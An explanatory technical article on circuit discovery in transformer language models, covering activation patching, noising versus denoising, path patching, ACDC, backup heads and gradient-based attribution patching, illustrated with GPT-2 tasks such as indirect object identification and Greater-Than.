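# Circuit discovery in neural networks: perturbation-based and same-class contrastive methods

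## Circuits, tasks and the two ways of comparing inputs

Circuit discovery is the search for the small part of a neural network that carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour through its internal components and their interactions. Engineers design the training process but not the procedure the network ends up using, so researchers have to recover that procedure afterwards. Most methods compare the network's internal activity on different inputs, and their findings depend heavily on which inputs they compare.

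The term "circuit" comes from research on vision. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues used it in *Zoom In* (2020) for a set of features in an image classifier joined by weighted connections, such as a curve detector that draws on simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues extended the approach to very small language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Researchers then traced circuits by hand in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Wang, Variengien and colleagues did this for a grammatical task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), and Hanna, Liu and Variengien did it for a simple mathematical task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed that such studies followed much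 the same workflow and automated its most laborious step, the search for the relevant connections.

### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all of this work now concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it maintains a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical encoding of the token and grows by addition as it passes through the layers. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position to another. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms the information at each position separately. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the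 stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial encoding, $h_{k-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the same stream once that layer's attention heads have added their output. After the last layer the model converts the stream into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

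Because the stream is a plain sum, the network can naturally be described as a graph. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads within a layer work independently and each contributes its own term to the sum. So every head and every MLP block can count as a node, and an edge can run from any node to any later one, since the later node's input includes the earlier node's output as a term. For example, a head in layer 2 can feed an MLP block in layer 10 directly, because the head's output stays in the stream unless another component cancels it.

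GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. If the input and output are added as nodes, there are about 11,600 permitted edges. Separating each head's query, key and value inputs raises the count to about 32,000, the figure Conmy and colleagues give. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. Researchers choose the level of detail, and a finer graph might have a node for each neuron or a separate node for each head at each token position. An edge always represents a direct effect at the chosen level, but a node can also affect the output through other nodes.

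### What makes a subgraph a circuit

A directed graph without loops, $G=(N,E)$, represents the network, with nodes $N$ and edges $E$. A circuit is a subgraph $C=(N_C,E_C)$, with $N_C\subseteq N$ and $E_C\subseteq E$, that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour.

It is difficult to define when part of a transformer is "responsible for" a behaviour, because that part cannot compute anything by itself. Its nodes need some inputs from outside it. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the whole network running and knocked out everything outside the circuit by replacing those activations with values that lack the relevant information. The resulting logits count as the circuit's output, and the circuit is faithful if they resemble the full model's. Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, since later nodes may depend on the average level of an activation, and Wang and colleagues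 found that zeros gave noisy results. They used averages over a second set of sentences instead. Saying that a subgraph "performs" a task therefore usually involves a second set of inputs, alongside those that show the behaviour.

Papers also differ on whether a circuit must be minimal and whether it covers a capability or a single prompt. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as a minimal subgraph that suffices for the task, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest one. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, represented by a whole dataset of prompts, from circuits for a single prompt, whose nodes are usually learned features rather than whole heads or blocks. Methods that compare inputs are mostly meant to find circuits for capabilities.

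### What fixes a task

"Addition" and "finding the indirect object" are human descriptions of tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) points out that nobody specifies such a task formally, and that in practice a dataset stands in for it. A circuit is therefore a result about the prompts in that dataset, and it may not hold for other prompts that a person would describe as the same task.

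A dataset alone doesn't identify the behaviour under study, because a model does many things at once on any prompt, most of them irrelevant to that behaviour. Researchers usually isolate the behaviour by comparing a clean input, which shows it, with a corrupted input, an altered version that changes or removes it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate how nearly the same clean prompt can yield three different sets of components, depending on the comparison. Their example is "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Comparing the network's activity on this prompt and on the same sentence in Italian shows where it represents the language. Using "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted input instead shows where it represents the landmark. If the two prompts end in "the city of" and "the country of", the differences concern which attribute of the landmark the model retrieves.

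The last ingredient is a number that measures the behaviour. The most common choice is the logit difference,

$$\mathrm{LD}(r,r')=\mathrm{logit}(r)-\mathrm{logit}(r'),$$

where $r$ is the correct answer and $r'$ a chosen wrong one. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If some component raises the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally, the logit difference between them does not move, so the metric isolates the choice between the names from whatever makes a name likely in the first place. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, which lets researchers credit individual components with a share of it. It has a weakness, though. It can rise because the wrong answer's score fell. Suppose the corrupted run favours the wrong name by 3 logits and the clean run favours the right one by 3. An intervention that merely wrecks the output and leaves both names level has already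 covered half the distance.

The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two whole probability distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Here $P(y)$ is the probability that the full model gives to token $y$ on the clean input, and $Q(y)$ is the probability after an intervention, for instance when only the circuit is left intact. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree on every token and positive otherwise. Computing it does not require choosing a wrong answer, and it penalises deviations in either direction. Some heads push against the correct answer, so a circuit that omits them can have a higher logit difference than the full model while matching its output distribution less closely. The KL divergence captures this mismatch, but it is also affected by irrelevant changes, such as a shift in probability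 among tokens unrelated to the task.

The choice of metric can affect which components activation patching finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) searched GPT-2 small for two heads already known to push the model away from the correct name. Using the same corrupted prompts, they found only one of the heads when they measured the probability of the correct answer, but both when they measured logit difference or KL divergence. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, and trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

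### Two standard tasks

Much of the literature tests its methods on the same two behaviours of GPT-2 small.

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete a sentence with the name that has occurred only once. The right answer is "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates. Across 100,000 of them, the mean logit difference between the correct name and the other one was 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. But the correct name's average probability was only 49%, so the logit difference leaves out much of the model's output on these prompts. For the reference prompts, Wang and colleagues kept the templates but used three unrelated names, so no name repeats and no single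 continuation is correct.

The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has appeared twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

Greater-Than is the task that Hanna and colleagues studied. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. Many answers are correct, so a single pair of logits will not do, and the metric is a probability difference:

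$$\sum_{y>YY}p_y-\sum_{y\le YY}p_y,$$

where $YY$ is the start year (32 in the example) and $p_y$ the probability of end year $y$. It runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averages 0.817. The corrupted input replaces the start year's last two digits with "01". Any component that depends on the start year will then favour years after 01 instead of years after 32, and so push up answers that are too early. In the circuit that Hanna and colleagues identified, attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP blocks of the last four layers raise the probability of later years.

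### Comparing across classes and within one

The standard way to study these tasks is to compare two prompts with different correct answers and find which parts of the network make the answer change. The two prompts form a cross-class pair, where a class is a set of inputs with the same correct answer. The basic technique, activation patching, copies an activation from the run on one prompt into the run on the other and measures how much the output changes.

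Swapping a component's activation between two inputs has no effect if the activation is identical on both, however much the behaviour depends on that component. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that handle the difference between the two people, but not components that would respond to any political leader or that make the answer a country. Researchers often want this, because they can leave out the shared components without having to understand them. But a circuit found using one kind of pair can therefore lack parts that the behaviour needs.

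The alternative is a same-class comparison, between different inputs that share a class. Here the researcher wants to know which parts the network uses for all of them, or where it treats them differently. IOI prompts can serve for either comparison:

| Comparison | One input | Another input | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-class | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Mary; John |
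| Same class (same answer) | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary; Mary |
| Same class (same behaviour) | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | When Alice and Tom went to the park, Tom handed a book to | Mary; Alice |

"Class" can mean a shared answer or, more loosely, a shared behaviour. The prompts in the top row have different answers but are both IOI prompts, so they belong to the same class only in the looser sense. Whether a comparison crosses classes therefore depends on which definition the researcher uses.

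Ordinary patching is poorly suited to two prompts with the same answer, because even exchanging every activation doesn't change the answer and so leaves no effect to divide among the components. Same-class methods therefore measure something on each input separately and compare the measurements. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes paraphrases of a prompt, computes how the model's error would respond to small changes in its weights, and looks for the directions of change that recur. This method ranks components without any corrupted input. Other methods look for subgroups within a single task. Rai and colleagues group a task's examples by which edges matter for each. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for every IOI prompt separately and finds that the circuits cluster by prompt format.

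Such comparisons have their own limitations. The parts of the network that all IOI prompts share may include those it uses for any English sentence, and the comparison alone doesn't show that they are irrelevant. Differences between circuits can also mislead. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied only how common the tokens were in a copying task and obtained circuits with different edges that seemed to perform the same computation.

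"Same-class contrastive" is a descriptive label for methods that do not form an established school and whose inventors rarely use the phrase. In this literature, "contrastive" usually refers to comparing inputs of different kinds. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for circuit analysis, applies the word to algorithms that need a pair of clean and corrupted prompts, as eleven of its thirteen do. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses "contrastive minimal pairs" whose members carry opposite labels. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) describes discovery as "contrastive by construction" because it compares high-scoring examples with low-scoring ones, which plays down components common to both groups.

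A method can work without corrupted inputs and still not be a same-class comparison. The two remaining algorithms in CircuitKIT use only clean prompts, but one learns which components the model can do without, and the other tracks how relevant information spreads through a single run. Conversely, a same-class comparison can rely on cross-class measurements. Rai and colleagues group examples of one task using scores computed from clean and corrupted pairs.

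## Activation patching and automated search by removal

Most circuit discovery methods either carry out activation patching or try to predict its results more cheaply. To patch one component, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Do the same for the corrupted prompt.
3. Run one of the two prompts again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its output with the stored value from the other prompt, and let every later component recompute from the altered residual stream.
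4. Compare the metric, usually the logit difference, with its value in the unpatched run.

The stored activations can be reused for every component, so a sweep takes one extra forward pass per component for each prompt pair. Patching the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 100 pairs takes 14,400 extra passes.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ran such a sweep on 1,000 IOI prompts, pairing each with a version that contains three unrelated names. Overwriting head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) with its value from the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by only 0.29 on average. This drop is surprisingly small for a name mover, one of the heads that copy the answer to the output, and it has to do with the direction of the patch.

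### The indirect effect and its two directions

The vocabulary comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that asks how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In patching, the cause is the change of prompt and the intermediate variable is a component $M$. Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one and $Y(x)$ the metric on $x$. Let $Y(x;M(x'))$ be the metric when the model runs on $x$ but $M$ has the value it takes on $x'$. The indirect effect through $M$ is then

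$$\mathrm{IE}_{\text{noise}}(M)=Y(x)-Y(x;M(x')),$$

averaged over prompt pairs. Researchers call this direction noising, because it puts a corrupted value into an otherwise clean run. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour returns:

$$\mathrm{IE}_{\text{denoise}}(M)=Y(x';M(x))-Y(x').$$

Recent interpretability papers call the noising quantity the natural indirect effect and the denoising quantity the pure indirect effect, but Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect matches the denoising quantity.

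Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. They illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies both word embeddings, the head and the neuron, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Restoring the head alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because the neuron also depends on the clean embedding of "Peace". A successful denoising patch late in the network therefore doesn't show that the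 earlier components are unimportant.

### Redundancy in a two-unit example

A two-unit example shows how badly either direction of patching can fail. Suppose units $a$ and $b$ both have the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, and the output $y$ combines them in one of three ways. The table gives the effect of each patch, which is the change in $y$.

| Patch | $y=\max(a,b)$ | $y=\min(a,b)$ | $y=(a+b)/2$ |
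|---|---|---|---|
| Noise $a$ alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise $b$ alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Noise both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoise $a$ alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Denoise $b$ alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Denoise both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the output is the maximum of the two units, noising either one leaves the other to hold the output at 1, so both look irrelevant although together they carry the whole output. Denoising finds both. When the output is the minimum, noising finds both units because each is necessary, but denoising finds neither because restoring one leaves the other at 0. Noising and denoising agree only for the average.

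The gap between the two effects measures how much a component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues call it the interaction:

$$\mathrm{INT}=\mathrm{IE}_{\text{noise}}-\mathrm{IE}_{\text{denoise}}=Y(x)-Y(x;M(x'))-Y(x';M(x))+Y(x').$$

The interaction equals −1 for each unit under the maximum, +1 under the minimum and 0 under the average. It is provably zero when the metric responds linearly to the residual stream over the range of values that the patches produce, but can be large otherwise. For head 9.9, the effect is 2.58 under denoising and 0.29 under noising, so the interaction is about −2.28. The head ranks first of 144 by denoising and twelfth by noising.

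The heads that help detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Noising ranks all nine of them among the top 26 heads, while denoising ranks only one there. Their signal is useful only if later heads are also processing a prompt with a repeated name, much as $a$ has no effect on the minimum of $a$ and $b$ when $b$ is 0.

Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two directions on these IOI prompts was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, it rose to 0.92 when the corrupted prompts only swapped the names, so how much the direction matters depends partly on the choice of corrupted prompt.

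### From nodes to paths

Patching a node changes the input of everything after it. The measured effect therefore mixes the node's direct contribution to the output with whatever later components do in response. Path patching separates these by sending the replacement value only along chosen connections.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the IOI circuit backwards. To test the connection from a head $h$ to a receiver $R$, they run the clean prompt and give $R$ the input it would have received if $h$ had its corrupted value and every other attention head kept its clean value. MLP blocks between $h$ and $R$ are recomputed, so they can pass the change on. Everything after $R$ then recomputes normally.

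Wang and colleagues first used the output logits as receivers. Patching the direct paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching the direct paths from 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. These two heads are negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit. Wang and colleagues then used the name movers' queries as receivers and found four heads that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. They continued back towards the input, examining at each stage what the new heads attended to and wrote.

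Path patching can also distinguish arrangements that node patching cannot. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component $A$ that might affect the output only through $B$, or might affect it directly while $B$ reads from $A$ and strengthens or dampens the signal. Patching the direct path from $A$ to the output has an effect only in the second case. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) turned the technique into a general formalism for claims about where in a network a behaviour is located.

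Path patching requires a new sweep over all earlier heads for each group of receivers. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) reduced this work by pruning heads first. They scored each head in two ways, one using its weights and its activations on clean prompts, the other using its weights and the difference between its clean and corrupted activations. They then ran path patching on the heads that survived under either score. Pruning removed 56% of the heads on average and cut the computation needed for the search by 60% to 93%, and the resulting circuits overlapped substantially with those from the full search. Pruning alone needed larger circuits to reach the same performance.

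### ACDC: deleting edges one at a time

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues proposed in 2023, turns this backward search into a fixed procedure. It starts with the full graph $G$ and keeps a current subgraph $H$, initially equal to $G$. To evaluate a subgraph, it runs the clean prompt but gives each deleted edge the value that the edge would carry on the corrupted prompt. It then computes the KL divergence between the full model's output distribution and the subgraph's, averaged over the prompts. The search proceeds as follows:

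1. Order the nodes from output to input.
2. At each node $v$, take its incoming edges one by one, starting with those from later layers.
3. For an edge from $w$ to $v$, delete it temporarily to form $H_{\text{new}}$.
4. Make the deletion permanent if
$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau,$$
and restore the edge otherwise.
5. When no edges remain to test, return $H$.

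A smaller threshold $\tau$ keeps more edges in the circuit. The threshold limits how much each deletion can raise the divergence but hardly limits the total increase. A thousand deletions that each raise the divergence by just under $\tau$ would all pass, so researchers have to check the finished circuit separately.

Each test takes a forward pass over the whole set of prompts. GPT-2 small, with separate query, key and value inputs, needs up to about 32,000 passes. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Conmy and colleagues' main IOI run, which used 50 prompts from a single template and did not separate these inputs, took eight minutes on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. Larger runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

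ACDC is also greedy. It never restores an edge it has deleted, and it tests each edge in a network altered by its earlier deletions. The order of the tests can therefore change the result. On one task, continuing repeated text, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits when they reversed the order of heads within each layer.

On Greater-Than, one run that used the task's probability difference instead of the KL divergence kept 68 edges. All of them belonged to the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. The manual circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues encoded it, so the run recovered only about a quarter of them.

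The main IOI run kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. They included name movers and the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and they were enough to complete the task. The paper is inconsistent about whether they also included heads that copy information from the previous token. The run missed the negative name movers, but a much lower threshold recovered them in a circuit of 443 edges, together with several heads that the manual analysis had not listed. When Conmy and colleagues optimised the logit difference instead, they did not recover the negative name movers at any threshold, as expected, since removing those heads improves that metric. The manual circuits are also imperfect standards, since the researchers who found them reported gaps in them.

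ACDC also misses one of the units in the two-unit example, $y=\max(a,b)$. It deletes whichever edge it tests first, because the other unit keeps the output at 1. It then keeps the remaining edge, because deleting that one too would change the output. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer where either of two heads could produce the output, and ACDC found only one of them. This is better than noising each unit separately, which would find neither, but which unit ACDC finds depends on the search order.

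### Backup heads

Real models also contain redundancy that appears only when components are removed. Wang and colleagues found that when they knocked out the name movers, other heads that had contributed little took over the copying. They called these backup name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight documented backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

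*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes such self-repair with a small causal model. An early component passes on the input, $x=u$, and a later one adds a response $f$, so that $y=x+f(x,u)$. If a researcher sets $x$ to 0 and the output doesn't change, two different responses could explain it. In erasure, $f=-x$, so the later component always cancels the earlier one and $y$ is 0 both before and after the intervention. In self-repair, the later component adds nothing while $x$ equals $u$ but adds $u$ when $x$ takes any other value, so $y$ stays at $u$ when $x$ is set to 0. Both cases give an ablation effect of zero, but $x$ normally produces the output only in the self-repair case. In practice the repair is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the Hydra study's estimate that backups replace about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablation still detects the original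 component but understates its importance.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare backups to the inputs of an OR gate, as in the maximum example, but the comparison is inexact. In that example, both units are active on the clean input, so denoising finds them. A dormant backup contributes nothing on the clean input, so copying its clean activation into a corrupted run adds no contribution. Gong and colleagues prove a related result. A dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score that uses only those measurements can distinguish them.

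Their remedy is to measure each head twice, once with a known set of primary heads $S$ in place and once with $S$ removed:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid S})-\mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

Removing head $u$ changes the logits by the vector $\delta z_u$ in the intact model and by $\delta z_{u\mid S}$ when $S$ has already been removed. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures how strongly such a change affects the output probabilities. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is, while a backup head scores high.

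With the three name movers as $S$, a documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. The result depended on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The method's weakness is that it requires already knowing the primary heads.

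The label "backup" also covers heads that behave differently. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues examined four backup heads that resemble name movers and found that three of them, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so these heads contribute in parallel. Removing the name movers raised the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 and switched head 11.2 from hurting the task to helping it.

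### AND, OR and adder gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the disagreement between noising and denoising to classify edges. A node that receives input from several others is an AND gate if it needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an adder gate if each contributes its own share. These correspond to the minimum, the maximum and the average in the two-unit example. Chen and colleagues run a search in both directions and compare the resulting circuits. They classify edges that appear only in the noising circuit as AND edges, those only in the denoising circuit as OR edges, and those in both as adder edges.

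They then tested the labels by deleting one or two edges into the same node. Deleting one edge did about as much damage as deleting two for AND gates, little damage for OR gates, and clearly less damage than deleting two for adders. In the IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, whereas AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

The scheme explains why the usual search by noising misses some edges. The smallest subgraph that reproduces the model's output needs every AND edge and every adder edge, but only one edge from each OR gate. A search that rewards small circuits will drop the other OR edges, and which one it keeps can vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead search for a circuit that performs well under both noising and denoising. With the same number of edges, removing such a circuit from the model hurt performance on IOI, Greater-Than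 and a grammatical agreement task more than removing one found by noising alone. Run on their own, the two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's output about equally well.

However, the labels are unreliable when one search returns a much larger circuit than the other, because adder edges then end up in the AND or OR group. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits about equal in size. They also acknowledge that the scheme doesn't cover gates such as exclusive-or. Some relationships in the IOI circuit don't fit it well either. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that the negative name mover 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 once head 8.6 is ablated. The two heads interact strongly, yet they neither substitute for each other nor jointly support the answer.

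### Scoring components in sets

Whole groups of heads can also interact. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues replaced the activations of all 26 heads in the IOI circuit with corrupted values, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Doing the same to all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit works, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted. Scores for individual heads could not predict this, and there are too many possible sets of heads ($2^{144}$) to test them all.

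Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, propose to learn which sets are worth testing. They use two devices. One is to patch several components together, so that a component and its substitute can fail at the same time. The other comes from the philosophy of causation, where a standard puzzle has Suzy's rock shatter a bottle just before Billy's would have done so. Her throw makes no difference to the outcome unless one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. Components that play this part are called witnesses. In a network they lie downstream of the patched set $M$, and the researcher pins them to the values they had before the patch, so that they can't compensate:

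$$\mathrm{NIE}_{M;W}=Y(x;M(x),W(x))-Y(x;M(x'),W(x)).$$

In the IOI circuit, ordinary noising gives the backup name movers as a group an effect of 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14. Pinning witnesses to their clean values reverses the order, with 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the primary name movers. Pinning helps when a backup reacts to damage, but not for $y=\max(a,b)$, where $b$ keeps its clean value of 1 anyway. In that case, only patching both units together reveals the effect.

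The witness-integrated set effect (WISE) is the average of such a score over many choices of $M$ and $W$. Its algorithm, JuntaLearner, searches for sets with a large WISE. Each attention head has a trainable number that controls how likely it is to be selected. At every step the algorithm draws several sets of $k$ heads, replaces each set's activations with corrupted values, measures the loss of performance, and uses gradients to raise the trainable numbers for heads in sets whose corruption hurts performance. The set size falls during training, for example from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 in GPT-2 small, because large sets expose joint effects while smaller ones help to distinguish the effects of individual heads. The algorithm then ranks heads by the sum of their gradients over the whole run, with limits on extreme values, and the top $\ell$ heads form the circuit of size $\ell$.

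Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested the method on five tasks each for GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured "kill", the share of the behaviour lost when the circuit's heads take corrupted values, and "net", which is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. Each score is an average over circuit sizes, weighted toward small circuits.

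| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Edge attribution patching (a gradient estimate) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution (trained to preserve the behaviour) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

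The tuned row probably overstates the advantage, because its settings are the ones that scored best on these same measures. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scores nearly the same on average as plain noising of single heads, if noising ranks heads by signed effect so that heads opposing the answer come last. On these tasks, scoring heads in isolation therefore hurts the results less than one would expect from the backup heads in IOI. JuntaLearner's clearest lead over the methods that need less compute is on Llama, the largest of the three models.

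The experiments support patching in sets. In a statistical model fitted to the training runs, training with shrinking sets beat training on single heads for all three models and all three measures. The evidence for using witnesses is weaker. Pinning all witnesses lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen3 it raised the net score but lowered the other two. The settings behind the table's second row use no witnesses.

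Matryoshka Attribution's results show that preserving a behaviour and disabling it can require different components. The method trains by corrupting everything outside the circuit, which is also how researchers measure faithfulness, and it did much better on faithfulness than on the net metric. For example, if $y=\max(a,b)$, a circuit containing only $a$ can preserve the output perfectly even though removing it changes nothing.

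JuntaLearner's running time depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts but not on the number of heads. On the slowest task for Llama, which has 1,024 heads, training took at most 16 minutes, while noising each head separately took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than noising each head separately.

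## Estimating patching effects with gradients

Exact activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component, so the number of passes grows quickly as the components get smaller. Patching each attention head of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed estimating all of these effects from gradients instead, and calculated that this would reduce the computation in this example by a factor of about 30,000.

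### A first-order estimate

Let $z$ and $z'$ be a component's activations on the clean prompt $x$ and the corrupted prompt $x'$. The gradient $\nabla_z Y(x)$ gives the rate at which the metric changes as each number in $z$ changes. Attribution patching assumes that this rate stays constant over the whole patch, which is a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$Y(x;z')\approx Y(x)+(z'-z)^\top\nabla_z Y(x).$$

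Rearranging gives an estimate of the noising effect, and the same expansion around the corrupted run gives one for denoising:

$$\mathrm{IE}_{\text{noise}}\approx(z-z')^\top\nabla_z Y(x),\qquad \mathrm{IE}_{\text{denoise}}\approx(z-z')^\top\nabla_z Y(x').$$

The two estimates differ only in which run supplies the gradient. One backward pass yields the gradient for every activation, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component. A layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, which is not generally true of exact effects because heads interact.

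A linear estimate should work best for small changes. Nanda found that on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it matched exact patching well for individual heads and most whole layers, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP block. Replacing the whole residual stream is a large change, and the next normalisation step responds to it nonlinearly. The first MLP block acts much like an extension of the token embeddings, and a point halfway between two tokens need not be a meaningful input for later layers. Nanda therefore recommended using attribution patching to explore and exact patching to check the top candidates.

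### Scoring edges and selecting a circuit

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges, a method known as edge attribution patching (EAP). A node's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ shifts the input of $v$ by $z'_u-z_u$. The score is that shift times the gradient with respect to the input of $v$:

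$$s(u,v)=(z'_u-z_u)^\top\nabla_v Y(x).$$

Each gradient can be paired with the shift from every earlier node, so scoring the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small takes no more passes than scoring its nodes. Node scores use the gradient at the node's own output instead. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) applies this version to single neurons.

Syed and colleagues averaged the absolute scores over prompt pairs and kept the top $k$ edges. They then compared how well EAP and ACDC recovered circuits that researchers had traced by hand for IOI, Greater-Than and Python docstring completion. EAP did best on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did best on the third.

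EAP achieved this success despite inaccurate estimates. On the docstring task, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in exact patching effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to remove most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, a combination that improved recovery on the docstring task.

Recovering known components is also a lenient test. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit had 0% faithfulness. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than had 51%.

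Part of the problem lies in how researchers turn scores into a circuit. Taking all edges above a threshold, or the top $k$, can leave nodes that receive nothing from the input or send nothing to the output. Such nodes can't contribute, so researchers prune them, and sometimes little is left. Hanna and colleagues use a greedy procedure instead:

1. Start with only the output logits in the circuit.
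2. Among the edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, add the one with the largest absolute score, together with the node it comes from.
3. Repeat until the circuit has $n$ edges, then prune any node without an incoming edge.

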